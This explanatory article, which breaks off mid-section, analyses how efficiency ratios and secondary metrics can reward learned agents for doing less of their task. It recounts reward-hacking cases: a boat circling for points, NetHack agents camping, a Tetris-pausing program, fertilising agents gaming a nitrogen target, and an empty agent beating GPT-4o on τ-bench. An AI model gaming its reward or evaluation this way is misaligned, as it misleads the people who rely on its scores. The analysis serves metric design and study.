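# When an efficiency ratio rewards inaction: how learned agents improve a secondary score at the expense of the main task

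## Learned agents, main scores and efficiency scores

A learned agent is a computer program that learned how to choose its actions through training, rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Learned agents steer simulated cars, decide how much fertiliser to apply to a simulated field, play video games, and answer questions with the help of search engines and other software. Evaluators usually report more than one number. The *primary metric* is the score for the agent's main task, such as crop yield, distance driven or correct answers. There is often also a *secondary metric*, a score for economy, safety or care. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a suite of 75 healthcare tasks for language-model agents, is typical in reporting how often each of six agents succeeded, along with what the agent cost to run and how long it took.

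Many secondary metrics are *efficiency ratios*, which divide what the agent achieved by what it spent or attempted. Such a ratio can rise because the agent wastes less or because it does less of the job. For example, a firm might measure a courier by parcels delivered per litre of fuel. The full round delivers 60 parcels on 10 litres, or 6 per litre. If the courier serves only the street beside the depot, delivering 12 parcels on 1 litre, the ratio doubles to 12 but 48 parcels go undelivered.

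The extreme case is the *do-nothing policy*, which never takes an action that uses resources. Nobody wants to deploy it, but it is a good test case. If an agent that never acts scores well on a metric, the metric rewards something other than the task.

### How reward shapes behaviour

Much of the trouble with such metrics starts in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical signal. *Planning or Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains a set of bearings, machine parts that wear out and fail. The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, here how much life each bearing has left. The *actions* are what the agent can do at each step, here maintain one of the bearings or do nothing, which programmers call a no-op. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, and here it includes a penalty for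 failures. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it is the only one of these four that training changes.

Nearly every algorithm uses the same learning cycle, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The agent observes the state, takes an action, then observes the next state and the reward. Over many rounds, the algorithm looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward. For tasks without a fixed end, Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step. The discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

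*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a method, now common for language models, that shows most clearly how a policy moves towards a larger total reward. The algorithm runs several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. It then makes the agent's actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the policy doesn't change. The calculation uses only the reward, not the designers' intentions, so if short drives or empty answers earn a higher reward, the policy drifts towards them.

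### The number in training and the number in the evaluation

An agent learns to raise its *training reward*, and people then judge it by an *evaluation metric*. The two can be the same, but designers often make them different on purpose. In the bearing study, the researchers multiplied the cost of failures during training only, hoping for a more careful policy, and then evaluated every agent on the original costs. Designers also use reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps when full success is too rare to learn from. This can lead the agent to pursue the intermediate steps instead of the goal. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

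That agent would be *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure without achieving what its designers wanted. A well-known real case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it in a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers. The agent's reward was the in-game score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

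The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) credits it to the economist Charles Goodhart (1984) and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997).

Kenton and colleagues also explain why designers keep running into this problem. For most tasks of any complexity, nobody can define and measure exactly what people want, so designers settle for a proxy that is easier to measure. Chess is an exception because its rules define a win. A goal like "grow a good crop without wasting fertiliser" is much harder to define.

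A secondary metric can end up in this condition by three routes, and the party responsible differs from one to the next.

The most direct route to gaming a metric is to train the agent on it. This can look reasonable beforehand, as it does in NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing, so researchers commonly train on the game's running score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and depth reached. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents camped on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of heading for the end of the game. The agents gamed the score in the sense that training pushed their policies into doing so, but they had no information that anyone objected.

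Designers can also game an efficiency ratio themselves, deliberately or not. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of an agent on a reward that counts only the primary metric, then publishes the version with the best efficiency ratio. None of the twenty was rewarded for economy, but the published agent may be the one that happened to act least. Choosing settings can have the same effect. The bearing study has a penalty multiplier and a wear threshold, and a team that chose such values by looking at a ratio would be optimising the ratio by hand. This is harder to spot than the CoastRunners boat's behaviour, because the training reward looks sound.

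A metric can also mislead readers when no agent has been optimised for it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Its airline section includes deliberately impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and refuse. An agent that returned nothing counted as successful on those requests. It scored 38%, ahead of the 35% scored by an agent built on the language model GPT-4o, so a reader who knew only the two percentages would have ranked the agents the wrong way round. The researchers built the empty agent themselves as a test, so the result shows that inaction could win, not that any competitor had tried it.

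The right fix depends on whether training caused the problem. A better training reward would have helped with the CoastRunners boat, but it can't fix a benchmark on which a program that was never trained scores 38%.

### Agents have no built-in laziness

A standard reinforcement-learning agent has no built-in tendency to save effort. Animals do, because effort uses energy and evolution has favoured creatures that save it, so people are inclined to see laziness when an agent stops working. A 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the agent's situation with a short imaginary dialogue in which the agent learns that it is in state 65, picks action 2, and receives a reinforcement of 7 units. The dialogue doesn't show whether action 2 means sprinting or standing still. Doing nothing is one of the available actions, and it has no advantage in effort over the others unless the reward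 gives it one. This is why agents that play Breakout, the Atari game with a paddle and a ball, often flick the paddle back and forth while the ball is far away. A human player would rest, but the agent gains nothing by resting.

Discounting is only an apparent exception, because it makes an agent with a goal worth reaching hurry towards it. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses an agent that can spend steps on "thought" actions, which change its internal state and earn nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, three such steps multiply the value of everything that follows by 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the paper proves that an optimal policy in this setting leaves them out. The agent drops these steps because they delay a reward.

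Inaction usually comes from the reward, the policy the agent starts from, or the difficulty of the task.

Researchers who want an agent to be economical have to build that into the reward. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the agent's choices in particular states depart from its overall habits. This penalty doesn't discourage action in general, since an agent that habitually acts incurs no extra penalty for acting. A reward can also favour inaction without an explicit penalty if every other option is worse. A program that a hobbyist published in 2013 to learn Nintendo games paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose.

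The starting policy determines which behaviours an agent finds early in training. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) trains agents to match or undercut the costs of human demonstrations, and gives a small example of how badly chosen costs can favour failure. Each intermediate state costs 10, as does the failure state, while the success state costs nothing. A human who succeeds after four intermediate states has a total cost of 40, and a slower run that succeeds after six has a cost of 60. A run that fails after two has a cost of only 30, the lowest of the three. The paper reports that agents learned to end episodes early in this way when training began from a random policy. This is probably because a random policy seldom reaches the goal and often fails quickly, so the algorithm mostly has low-cost failures to compare.

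A task's difficulty affects training through the group comparison that Li and Shi describe. For example, an agent might make four attempts at a task that is too hard for it, with a penalty of 0.1 per action. The attempts use three, two, one and zero actions, and all of them fail, so their rewards are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0. The average is −0.15, and the attempt with no actions has the highest reward, so training makes inaction more likely. If one attempt had succeeded and earned a reward of 1, its reward would have been far above the others, and training would have moved the policy towards acting.

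Li and Shi call the result the inaction trap. They penalize only forbidden actions, but an agent can still avoid every penalty by never acting. When they trained agents with a penalty but no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every training run, while the configurations without a penalty kept making progress. They are confident in the pattern but not its exact size, because results varied a good deal between runs of the larger models.

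### Restraint that serves the task

Doing nothing is the right action for a maintenance agent while every bearing has plenty of life left. *Planning or Learning* limits inaction with a rule that removes the no-op from the list of actions whenever a working bearing falls below 25% of its estimated life. Above that level, the rule doesn't limit how long the agent can wait.

Usefully restrained agents hold back only where acting would be wrong or wasteful. Li and Shi tested for this on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. They compared agents rewarded only for the outcome with agents that were also penalised for destructive commands. The penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. A policy of doing nothing would have had no violations, but the penalised agents also issued about 13 productive commands per episode,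 against about 4 for the others, so their improvement did not come from inaction. The small model in this experiment rarely solved the tasks under either scheme (about 10% against 12%, a gap well within the noise), so it remains unclear how a more capable model would compare under the two schemes. On simpler customer-service and system-administration tasks, which the agents could mostly solve, violations fell almost to zero while success stayed high and the number of actions hardly changed.

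A violation count alone can't distinguish an agent that follows the rules from one that does nothing, and neither can a score on requests that should be refused. On τ-bench's impossible tasks, an agent that looks up the fare rules and declines to change a non-refundable ticket gets the same score as one that returns an empty response. Their scores would differ on a request to change a refundable ticket, which only the first agent would complete.

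## Why a ratio favours small efforts, and what happens when it is combined with the main score

The courier who served only the nearest street delivered a fifth of the parcels and doubled the ratio of parcels to fuel. The ratio rose because the courier could deliver more parcels with the first litre of fuel than with later ones. Many tasks have similar diminishing returns.

Suppose an agent can spend from 0 to 4 units of some input, such as fuel, fertiliser or searches. If it spends nothing, the output is 20. If it spends 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, the output is 50, 70, 80 or 84. These numbers are hypothetical, and the results below are calculated from them, not taken from published research.

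| Input | Output | Added by the last unit | Output per unit of input | Gain over doing nothing, per unit | Output minus 8 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | undefined | undefined | 20 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 42 |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 54 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 26.7 | 20 | 56 |
| 4 | 84 | 4 | 21 | 16 | 52 |

### Marginal and average return

The third column is the *marginal return*, the extra output from one more unit of input. The fourth is the average return, which is the efficiency ratio. An average falls whenever the next item is below it. After 1 unit the average is 50, and the second unit adds only 20, so the average drops to 35 even though the second unit may still be well worth using.

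Let f(u) be the output from input u. The slope of the ratio f(u)/u is [f′(u) − f(u)/u] / u, where f′(u) is the marginal return. Since u is positive, the ratio falls exactly when the marginal return is below the average return.

With diminishing returns, each unit of input adds less output than the one before, and so less than the average of all the units so far. If doing nothing produces zero or more output, the ratio of output to input therefore falls as input increases, and the agent that spends least has the best ratio.

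This gets much worse when doing nothing still produces a positive output. The ratio is the sum of f(0)/u and [f(u) − f(0)]/u. The first term counts output that would have appeared anyway, and it grows without limit as u approaches zero. If output rises linearly over the first unit, an agent that uses 0.1 units gets an output of 23 and a ratio of 230. At 0.01 units the ratio is 2,030.

An obvious fix is to subtract the do-nothing output before dividing, which gives the values in the fifth column (30, 25, 20 and 16). The ratio can no longer grow without limit, but 1 unit still scores almost twice as high as 4.

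Subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of input works differently from using a ratio. With a penalty of 8 per unit, the third unit is worth using because it adds 10, but the fourth adds only 4, so 3 units is best. Any penalty between 4 and 10 gives the same answer. Above 30, doing nothing becomes the best choice.

Someone has to choose the size of a subtracted penalty, and a ratio is appealing partly because it seems to avoid that choice. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) make this point about finance in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. An investor who subtracts a penalty for risk must decide how large to make it, which can be subjective, whereas reward per unit of risk looks more straightforward.

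### Tasks that need a minimum effort

The argument so far assumes that the first unit of effort is worth the most. This isn't true for a courier who uses the first litre of fuel just to drive to town, before delivering anything.

Suppose that doing nothing now produces no output, that the first 2 units of input go to setup and also produce none, and that the next four units add 30, 20, 10 and 4 as before. Total inputs of 3, 4, 5 and 6 then give outputs of 30, 50, 60 and 64, and the ratios are 10, 12.5, 12 and 10.7. The ratio rises with the fourth unit, which adds 20 when the average is 10, and falls with the fifth, which adds 10 when the average is 12.5. When input can vary smoothly, the ratio peaks where marginal and average return are equal.

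Biologists know this condition from the study of foraging. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) describes a model in which an animal feeds in a patch, and the total food it has gathered there starts at zero, climbs, and eventually levels off. The model predicts that the animal should leave when its current rate of gain has dropped to the average for the whole habitat. Travel between patches corresponds to the set-up cost.

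When a task takes more effort to set up, the ratio peaks at a higher level of effort. If set-up took 6 units instead of 2, the best ratio would come after three productive units instead of two. A ratio is therefore fairly unlikely to reward complete inaction when a task takes a lot of effort to start and gives no score to an agent that never begins. It can still make an agent stop early. Suppose set-up takes 2 units, and a further unit of effort is worthwhile if it adds more than 8 to the main score. The third productive unit is then worthwhile, but the ratio peaks at the second.

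### When the ratio is the right goal

Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues (1994), in *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory*, explain why early foraging theorists rejected efficiency as an animal's goal. An animal that gains 2 joules by spending 1 has an efficiency ratio of 2 and a surplus of 1 joule. One that gains 5 joules by spending 3 has a lower ratio, about 1.7, but a larger surplus of 2 joules.

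Yet later measurements of honeybees, and of the flight speeds of birds feeding their young, fitted the efficiency ratio better than the net rate of gain. Ydenberg and colleagues explain this by a limit on how much energy a parent bird can use for deliveries in a day. If the bird reaches that limit, the food it delivers equals the limit multiplied by the ratio of energy delivered to energy used, so the highest ratio brings the chicks the most food. If daylight runs out first, a faster but less efficient pace can deliver more, and this advantage grows with how fast the bird can feed itself.

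A ratio is a sensible goal when the input is scarce and whatever the agent saves goes into more work of the same kind. With 12 units of input and 12 copies of the task in the table, spending 1 unit on each copy gains 360 over doing nothing, while spending 4 units on each of three copies gains only 192. But if there is one copy of the task and no other use for the input, the saved units achieve nothing. Evaluators who score a single field or drive by its ratio treat the savings as if they could be used elsewhere.

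### Adding the two scores

Many evaluators report one number that combines both metrics. Because the metrics have different units, evaluators often start by dividing each one by the best value in the field. The comparison below covers inputs 1 to 4 because the ratio is undefined at zero.

| Input | Output ÷ 84 | Ratio ÷ 50 | Average of the two | Output × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2,500 |
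| 2 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 2,450 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 2,133 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1,764 |

With equal weights, 1 unit gets the highest total and 4 units get the lowest, although 1 unit produces 40% less output than 4. Going from 1 unit to 4 raises the scaled output by 0.40 but lowers the scaled ratio by 0.58, so the ratio has more influence on the total even though the weights are equal.

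A heavier weight on the main score helps, but the increase has to be large. One unit ranks first until the weight on output reaches about 0.56, two units from there to 0.58, and three units from 0.58 to 0.70. The agent with the highest output ranks first only above about 0.70.

The scaling matters as much as the weights. Some evaluators rescale each score so that the worst value among the options compared becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. With equal weights, 3 units then wins narrowly, at 0.539 against 0.535 for 2 units, while 1 and 4 units tie at 0.5. Designers who choose a scaling after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner, even unintentionally.

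Dividing by the best value also lets one nearly idle agent change all the other agents' scores. If the agent that spends 0.1 units joins the comparison, its ratio of 230 becomes the new best value, and it wins the equal-weight average with 0.64. The other ratios are all less than a quarter of that best value, so output now decides the order among the remaining agents. The agent that spends 4 units moves from last to first among the original four, even though none of them has changed.

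Subtracting the do-nothing output before computing both metrics improves matters. The equal-weight average then favours 2 units, with 3 close behind.

### Multiplying and ranking

A product looks stricter than a sum because a very low value on either metric pulls the whole score down. The driving score in the section on simulated driving is a product for this reason. When one of the metrics is an efficiency ratio, output counts twice because it is also the ratio's numerator, so the product is f(u)²/u. Doubling the input raises this product only if output grows by a factor of more than √2, or about 1.41. Going from 1 unit to 2 raises output by a factor of 1.40, so 1 unit scores slightly higher.

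Weights, applied as exponents, can change the result here too. If output has weight a and the ratio has weight 1 − a, the combined score simplifies to f(u) divided by u raised to the power 1 − a. Four units then win only when a is above about 0.83, a higher threshold than the 0.70 for the sum.

Multiplying the main score by the ratio gives f(u)²/u, which guards against inaction only if doing nothing produces zero output. The product then shrinks to zero along with the input. If doing nothing produces positive output, the product still grows without limit as the input approaches zero. When output is measured as the gain over doing nothing, the products for 1 to 4 units of input are 900, 1,250, 1,200 and 1,024, so 2 units give the highest score.

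Ranking avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of the agents on each metric. In the example, the output ranking runs 4, 3, 2, 1 and the ratio ranking runs 1, 2, 3, 4, so every agent has an average rank of 2.5. The agents will tie like this whenever output always rises with input and the ratio always falls. Ranking ignores the size of each gain, so it makes no difference that the second unit adds 20 and the fourth adds only 4.

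When agents tie like this, a weak newcomer can decide which of them comes first. Suppose a wasteful agent joins that spends 4 units for an output of 75. It ranks last on the ratio and third on output. This pushes the agents with 1 and 2 units down a place on output, so the agents with 3 and 4 units now share the lead. If the newcomer instead spends 1 unit for an output of 40, it ranks second on the ratio and last on output, and the agent already there with 1 unit wins outright.

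### Averaging over many episodes

Evaluators usually test an agent over many episodes. To get a single ratio, they can either divide total output by total input or compute a ratio for each episode and average those.

Suppose a steady agent uses 2 units in every episode, while an erratic one alternates between 1 and 3. Over two episodes, both use 4 units, but the steady agent produces 140 and the erratic one 130. Dividing total output by total units gives 35 for the steady agent and 32.5 for the erratic one, which ranks them correctly. Averaging the episode ratios instead gives 35 and 38.3, because the erratic agent's 1-unit episode has a ratio of 50 and counts as much as its 3-unit episode. An agent can raise this kind of average by using very few units in some episodes and too many in others.

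In *Rate currencies and the foraging starling* (1996), Bateson and Kacelnik tested which of these two quantities governs starlings' choices. In their earlier work, the birds chose between five units of food after 20 seconds and the same amount after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. If we count only the delays, the fixed option gives 0.25 units per second. The variable option gives 0.16 if we divide total food by total delay and 1.04 if we average the two ratios. The birds strongly preferred the variable option, which earned them less food in the long run.

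The 1996 experiment measured how strong this preference was in six birds. A computer adjusted the fixed delay after each pair of choices until the birds were indifferent. Counting only the delays, the birds should be indifferent at 31.5 seconds if they divide totals and at 4.8 seconds if they average the ratios. They settled at an average of 5.61 seconds. Bateson and Kacelnik concluded that starlings value food by the average of ratios and ignore some of the waiting time between trials.

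Researchers sometimes use the average of ratios because their data come in separate trials. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* uses this average for mice that press levers for rewards, but notes that it is not the theoretically optimal goal. Many benchmarks for learned agents similarly produce one score per episode, and averaging those scores is the easiest option to program.

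### The price inside a ratio

A ratio of output to input implicitly sets a weight on input, even though the evaluator never chooses one. This follows from a method that W. Dinkelbach published in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967), building on a theorem by R. Jagannathan. Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues (1976) state the result in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems*. A number is the best attainable ratio exactly when the best attainable value of output minus that number times input is zero.

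If the best ratio is 50, no option produces more than 50 per unit of input. Subtracting 50 per unit of input from each option's output therefore leaves zero for the options with the best ratio and a negative number for all others. In the example, the result is 0 for 1 unit, −30 for 2, −70 for 3 and −116 for 4. Maximising the ratio picks the same option as maximising output minus 50 per unit of input.

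Nobody knows the best ratio in advance, so the method finds it in rounds:

1. Pick any starting price.
2. Find the option with the largest output minus cost at that price.
3. Compute that option's ratio and use it as the new price.
4. Stop when the price no longer changes.

The gains over doing nothing are 30, 50, 60 and 64 for 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. At a price of zero, 4 units are best, and their ratio is 16. At a price of 16, the profits are 14, 18, 12 and 0, so 2 units are best, with a ratio of 25. At 25, only 1 unit makes a profit, and its ratio is 30. At 30, the best profit is zero and the method stops. As the price rose from 0 to 25, the agent went from buying 4 units to buying 1.

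The search is usually quick. *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* proves that it converges superlinearly, so each round removes a larger share of the remaining error than the one before. Ma and colleagues give their own proof and show that the ratio improves in every round until it reaches its best value.

The final price depends on the best attainable ratio, not on what the input costs, so the agent makes the same choice whether fuel costs 8 per unit or 1. With the original outputs, the price is 50, but even the first unit adds only 30, so no unit is worth buying. An agent allowed to use no input would do so and keep its output of 20. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the input to be above zero. If the agent can use ever smaller positive amounts, there is no best ratio, and the price rises without limit.

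### Training an agent on a ratio

Researchers have studied ratios as the training goal itself using Markov decision processes, the mathematical model of states, actions and rewards behind most reinforcement learning. Suttle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found very little earlier research on learning algorithms for ratios. In *Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes*, they introduced two algorithms that maximise long-run average reward divided by long-run average cost. This corresponds to dividing totals, so it avoids the trouble with erratic agents.

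Ordinary algorithms struggle with ratios because they rely on sums. Dynamic programming, the technique behind many of them, values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. It can ignore the past because the past adds the same amount to every option. Ratios don't split up this way, as Ma and colleagues explain. Suppose an action adds 20 units of output for one more unit of input. If an agent has produced 50 from 1 unit, the action lowers its ratio from 50 to 35. If it has produced 50 from 5 units, the same action raises its ratio from 10 to 11.7, even if the agent is in the same state in both cases.

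Dinkelbach's method replaces the ratio with a sum over steps. With a fixed coefficient, the reward at each step is the output minus that coefficient times the input, so ordinary algorithms apply. *Asynchronous Fractional Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing* (2024) uses this reformulation with neural networks to keep information on a network fresh, a problem where the quantity to minimise is a ratio. Its objective subtracts a coefficient times the elapsed time at each step, then adds up the steps.

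Subtracting a fixed penalty per unit from output, instead of using a ratio, also helps with a statistical problem. A learning algorithm learns from samples of an agent's behaviour, and the ratio in a small sample is biased. Suppose the erratic agent now picks 1 or 3 units at random. Its true long-run ratio is 32.5, but an algorithm that computes the ratio from one episode at a time will get 38.3 on average, and from pairs of episodes about 35.4. Larger batches reduce the error, but they give the algorithm only one number for many episodes, and so less information about which actions were good. Output minus a fixed penalty per unit has no such bias, because its expected average is the same at any batch size.

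A ratio reward causes the most trouble when inputs are small. In the group comparison that Li and Shi describe, suppose five attempts spend 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and the reward is each attempt's ratio of output to input. The rewards are 230, 50, 35, 26.7 and 21, with an average of 72.5. Only the nearly idle attempt is above average, so training discourages the other four. If the reward is instead output minus 8 per unit spent, the average is about 45, and the attempts that spend 2, 3 and 4 units are above it.

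Samples are noisy even without such extremes. Ma and colleagues list high variance, slow convergence and sensitivity to the size of each adjustment as known weaknesses of methods that use samples to estimate how to adjust a policy. An algorithm for ratios has these difficulties in addition to its own.

### Keeping inaction out of the solution

Researchers who use ratio objectives have to handle denominators of zero, and their solutions show how to keep idle policies from scoring best. Ma and colleagues study the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's reward by its variability and so is undefined or infinite for a policy with no variability. They first subtract the best reward available without risk, much as one would subtract the do-nothing output. They then assign every risk-free policy a large artificial variance so that the algorithm won't choose it.

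Von Essen and Jobstmann (2011), in *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives*, add 1 to the denominator instead. They study endless runs in which the denominator keeps growing, so the added 1 makes no difference. In a short episode it can matter a lot. Adding 1 to each input in the example gives ratios of 20, 25, 23.3, 20 and 16.8 for 0 to 4 units. One unit still has the highest ratio, and doing nothing has the same ratio as 3 units.

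Their main example also shows how a ratio can discourage inaction. A server handles requests from two clients and must never acknowledge both at once. It could obey this rule by never acknowledging anyone, but its goal is to minimise requests per useful acknowledgement, and an idle server gets the worst possible ratio. Requests keep coming when the server is idle, and one of the clients becomes more likely to send another after being ignored. An efficiency ratio favours inaction only when doing less also reduces the input, which here is the number of requests.

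Von Essen and Jobstmann also give the worst possible value to any system that breaks its logical rules, however good its ratio. This works like a gate that gives no credit for efficiency unless the task is complete. However, it protects the task only if the rules require the system to complete it, and the rule about acknowledgements doesn't require that.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, warn that a system may maximise reward per unit of cost "by doing useless things", so they also require their robot to do its task, which is to keep returning to certain places forever. Their method first finds the policy with the best ratio, ignoring this requirement. It then mixes in, with a small probability at each step, a second policy that eventually visits everywhere. The smaller that probability, the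 closer the robot's ratio stays to the best one.

The requirement sets no minimum frequency for the visits. If the most efficient policy never goes near the required places, a robot can meet the requirement while visiting them very rarely. Chen and colleagues note that a robot with unlimited memory could reach the best possible ratio exactly, but its visits would become less and less frequent over time.

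## Fertilising crops: nitrogen use efficiency rises when the agent applies less

Farmers apply nitrogen fertiliser because a shortage of nitrogen limits harvests in most of the world, so the primary metric for a fertilising agent is crop yield. Nitrogen that the crop doesn't take up can leach into groundwater as nitrate or escape into the air, partly as the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide. A common secondary metric is therefore *nitrogen use efficiency*, the nitrogen in the harvested crop divided by all the nitrogen that went into the field. If 200 kg per hectare goes in and the grain contains 160 kg, the efficiency is 0.8 and the other 40 kg is the *nitrogen surplus*.

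Oenema, Brentrup and colleagues (2015) proposed this definition as a common standard in *Nitrogen Use Efficiency (NUE)*, which they wrote for the EU Nitrogen Expert Panel. The trade association Fertilizers Europe brought together the panel's scientists, officials and industry representatives. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, defines the ratio the same way.

### Crops without fertiliser

An unfertilised field still produces a crop, because soil stores nitrogen in organic matter and slowly releases it in forms that roots can absorb. Oenema and colleagues report that harvests from unfertilised plots contain from 25 kg to 100 kg or more of nitrogen per hectare a year. The low figure comes from Broadbalk, a wheat experiment in England that began in 1843, where some plots have had no fertiliser or manure for over 150 years. The high figures come from land that farmers had fertilised regularly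 until recently. On tea plantations in Kenya with a history of heavy fertilising, older bushes hardly responded to new fertiliser over two years.

Doing nothing therefore produces a positive output, so whether the ratio can grow without limit depends on what counts as input. The panel counts fertiliser, manure, seed, nitrogen that microbes fix from the air, and nitrogen deposited from the atmosphere. Seed and deposition supply some nitrogen even if the farmer applies none, so the denominator stays above zero. Many field trials count only fertiliser, so an unfertilised plot has a denominator of zero and its efficiency is undefined.

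Even when every nitrogen input is counted, applying no fertiliser can score extremely well. Suppose seed and deposition supply 20 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and an unfertilised crop on rich soil yields 100 kg. The efficiency is 100/20, or 5. A neighbouring field that receives a further 220 kg from fertiliser and yields 190 kg has an efficiency of 190/240, or 0.79.

In the first field, at least 80 kg of the harvested nitrogen came from the soil's reserves. Agronomists call this *soil mining*. If it continues for long enough, the soil loses fertility and harvests shrink, as they did on Broadbalk's unfertilised plots. An efficiency above 1 means the harvest removed more nitrogen than went in. The panel sets its warning line lower, at 0.9, because every field loses some nitrogen to air and water, so even a field slightly below 1 may be using up its reserves.

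Soil mining is sometimes good practice. Oenema and colleagues point out that a crop can use up leftover nitrogen from earlier years before it leaches away, and that farmers with very fertile soil may want to exceed a nitrogen use efficiency of 0.9 for a limited time. A high ratio in one year is therefore a warning, and only records over several years can show whether the soil is running down.

### The expert panel's target band

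The panel recommends reading the ratio together with the harvest and the surplus. Its example for a cropping system sets three targets:

- efficiency between 0.5 and 0.9
- at least 80 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year in the harvest
- a surplus of at most 80 kg per hectare a year

These figures are tentative, and the panel says they should vary with crop, soil and climate. Olive orchards, for example, yield less than 20 kg of nitrogen per hectare, so they could never meet the minimum harvest.

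The do-nothing policy shows why the panel's test must include both a ceiling on efficiency and a minimum harvest. On the rich soil above, the unfertilised crop contains 100 kg of nitrogen and leaves no surplus, so it meets the surplus and harvest targets. Only the efficiency ceiling of 0.9 rules it out. On the Broadbalk plot left unfertilised since the nineteenth century, the harvest contains about 25 kg of nitrogen, and the atmosphere supplies about 30 kg. The efficiency is therefore about 0.83 and the surplus about 5 kg. Both meet their targets, so only the minimum harvest rules out the policy there.

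### Training an agent on the ratio

*CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021) introduced a simulated wheat field in which an agent could learn fertilising policies that do less harm to the environment. Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) extended CropGym in *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* and made nitrogen use efficiency part of the training reward.

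The simulator, WOFOST, models the growth of winter wheat at Lelystad in the Netherlands, along with the movement of water and nitrogen through the soil. Each week the agent receives measurements such as the crop's growth stage, the nitrate in the soil and recent rainfall, then applies between 0 and 80 kg of nitrogen per hectare, in steps of 10. The total nitrogen input also includes 3.5 kg in the seed and some deposited from the atmosphere, so it can't reach zero even if the agent applies none. The published results imply that seed and deposition together supply roughly 20 kg.

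The agent receives its main reward at harvest:

reward = (efficiency score × surplus score) + yield score

The efficiency score is 1 when efficiency is between 0.5 and 0.9, and falls steadily outside that range, reaching 0 at an efficiency of 1.9. The surplus score is 1 for a surplus between 0 and 40 kg, half the panel's maximum, and reaches 0 at −100 and 140 kg. The yield score runs from about 0, for an unfertilised crop on poor soil, to about 1, for the crop's average potential yield. It counts only if efficiency and surplus are both within range. During training, Baja and colleagues added small rewards for exploring unfamiliar situations, because a single reward at the end of a season gives an agent little to learn from.

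This reward favours saving nitrogen over yield. A season with a poor yield still scores at least 1 if it meets both targets, which is more than the 0.8 for a season with an excellent yield and a surplus of 60 kg. The formula sets no minimum harvest, so an unfertilised plot like Broadbalk's would score about 1.

The test seasons at Lelystad start with 70 kg of nitrate per hectare in the soil, so leaving the crop unfertilised would probably push efficiency far above the rewarded range. If the grain contained 60 kg of nitrogen and the input was 20 kg, the efficiency would be 3 and the reward zero.

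### How early agents gamed the target

In early experiments, agents exploited the efficiency target by holding back fertiliser until shortly before harvest. Baja and colleagues call this reward hacking and explain the delay as a way to reduce input and raise efficiency.

The late application probably lowered an efficiency that had become too high. For example, the crop with 60 kg of nitrogen in its grain and an input of 20 kg has an efficiency of 3 and a surplus of −40 kg. If the agent applies another 60 kg just before harvest, the crop can hardly use it, but the input rises to 80 kg. Efficiency drops to 0.75 and the surplus rises to 20 kg, which puts both within range. The reward goes from 0 to at least 1 without any extra grain. The agents did learn this behaviour in training, but the paper gives no figures for these early runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

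The researchers responded with two limits. An agent may fertilise at most four times a season, and only between the crop's emergence and its flowering. They trained the agents with a Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. This version adds a penalty for each broken limit, multiplied by a coefficient that grows as long as the agent keeps breaking that limit, so the researchers don't have to guess the right size of penalty in advance.

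### Results across 39 years of weather

Baja and colleagues compared their agent with three others, each trained on a reward from earlier research:

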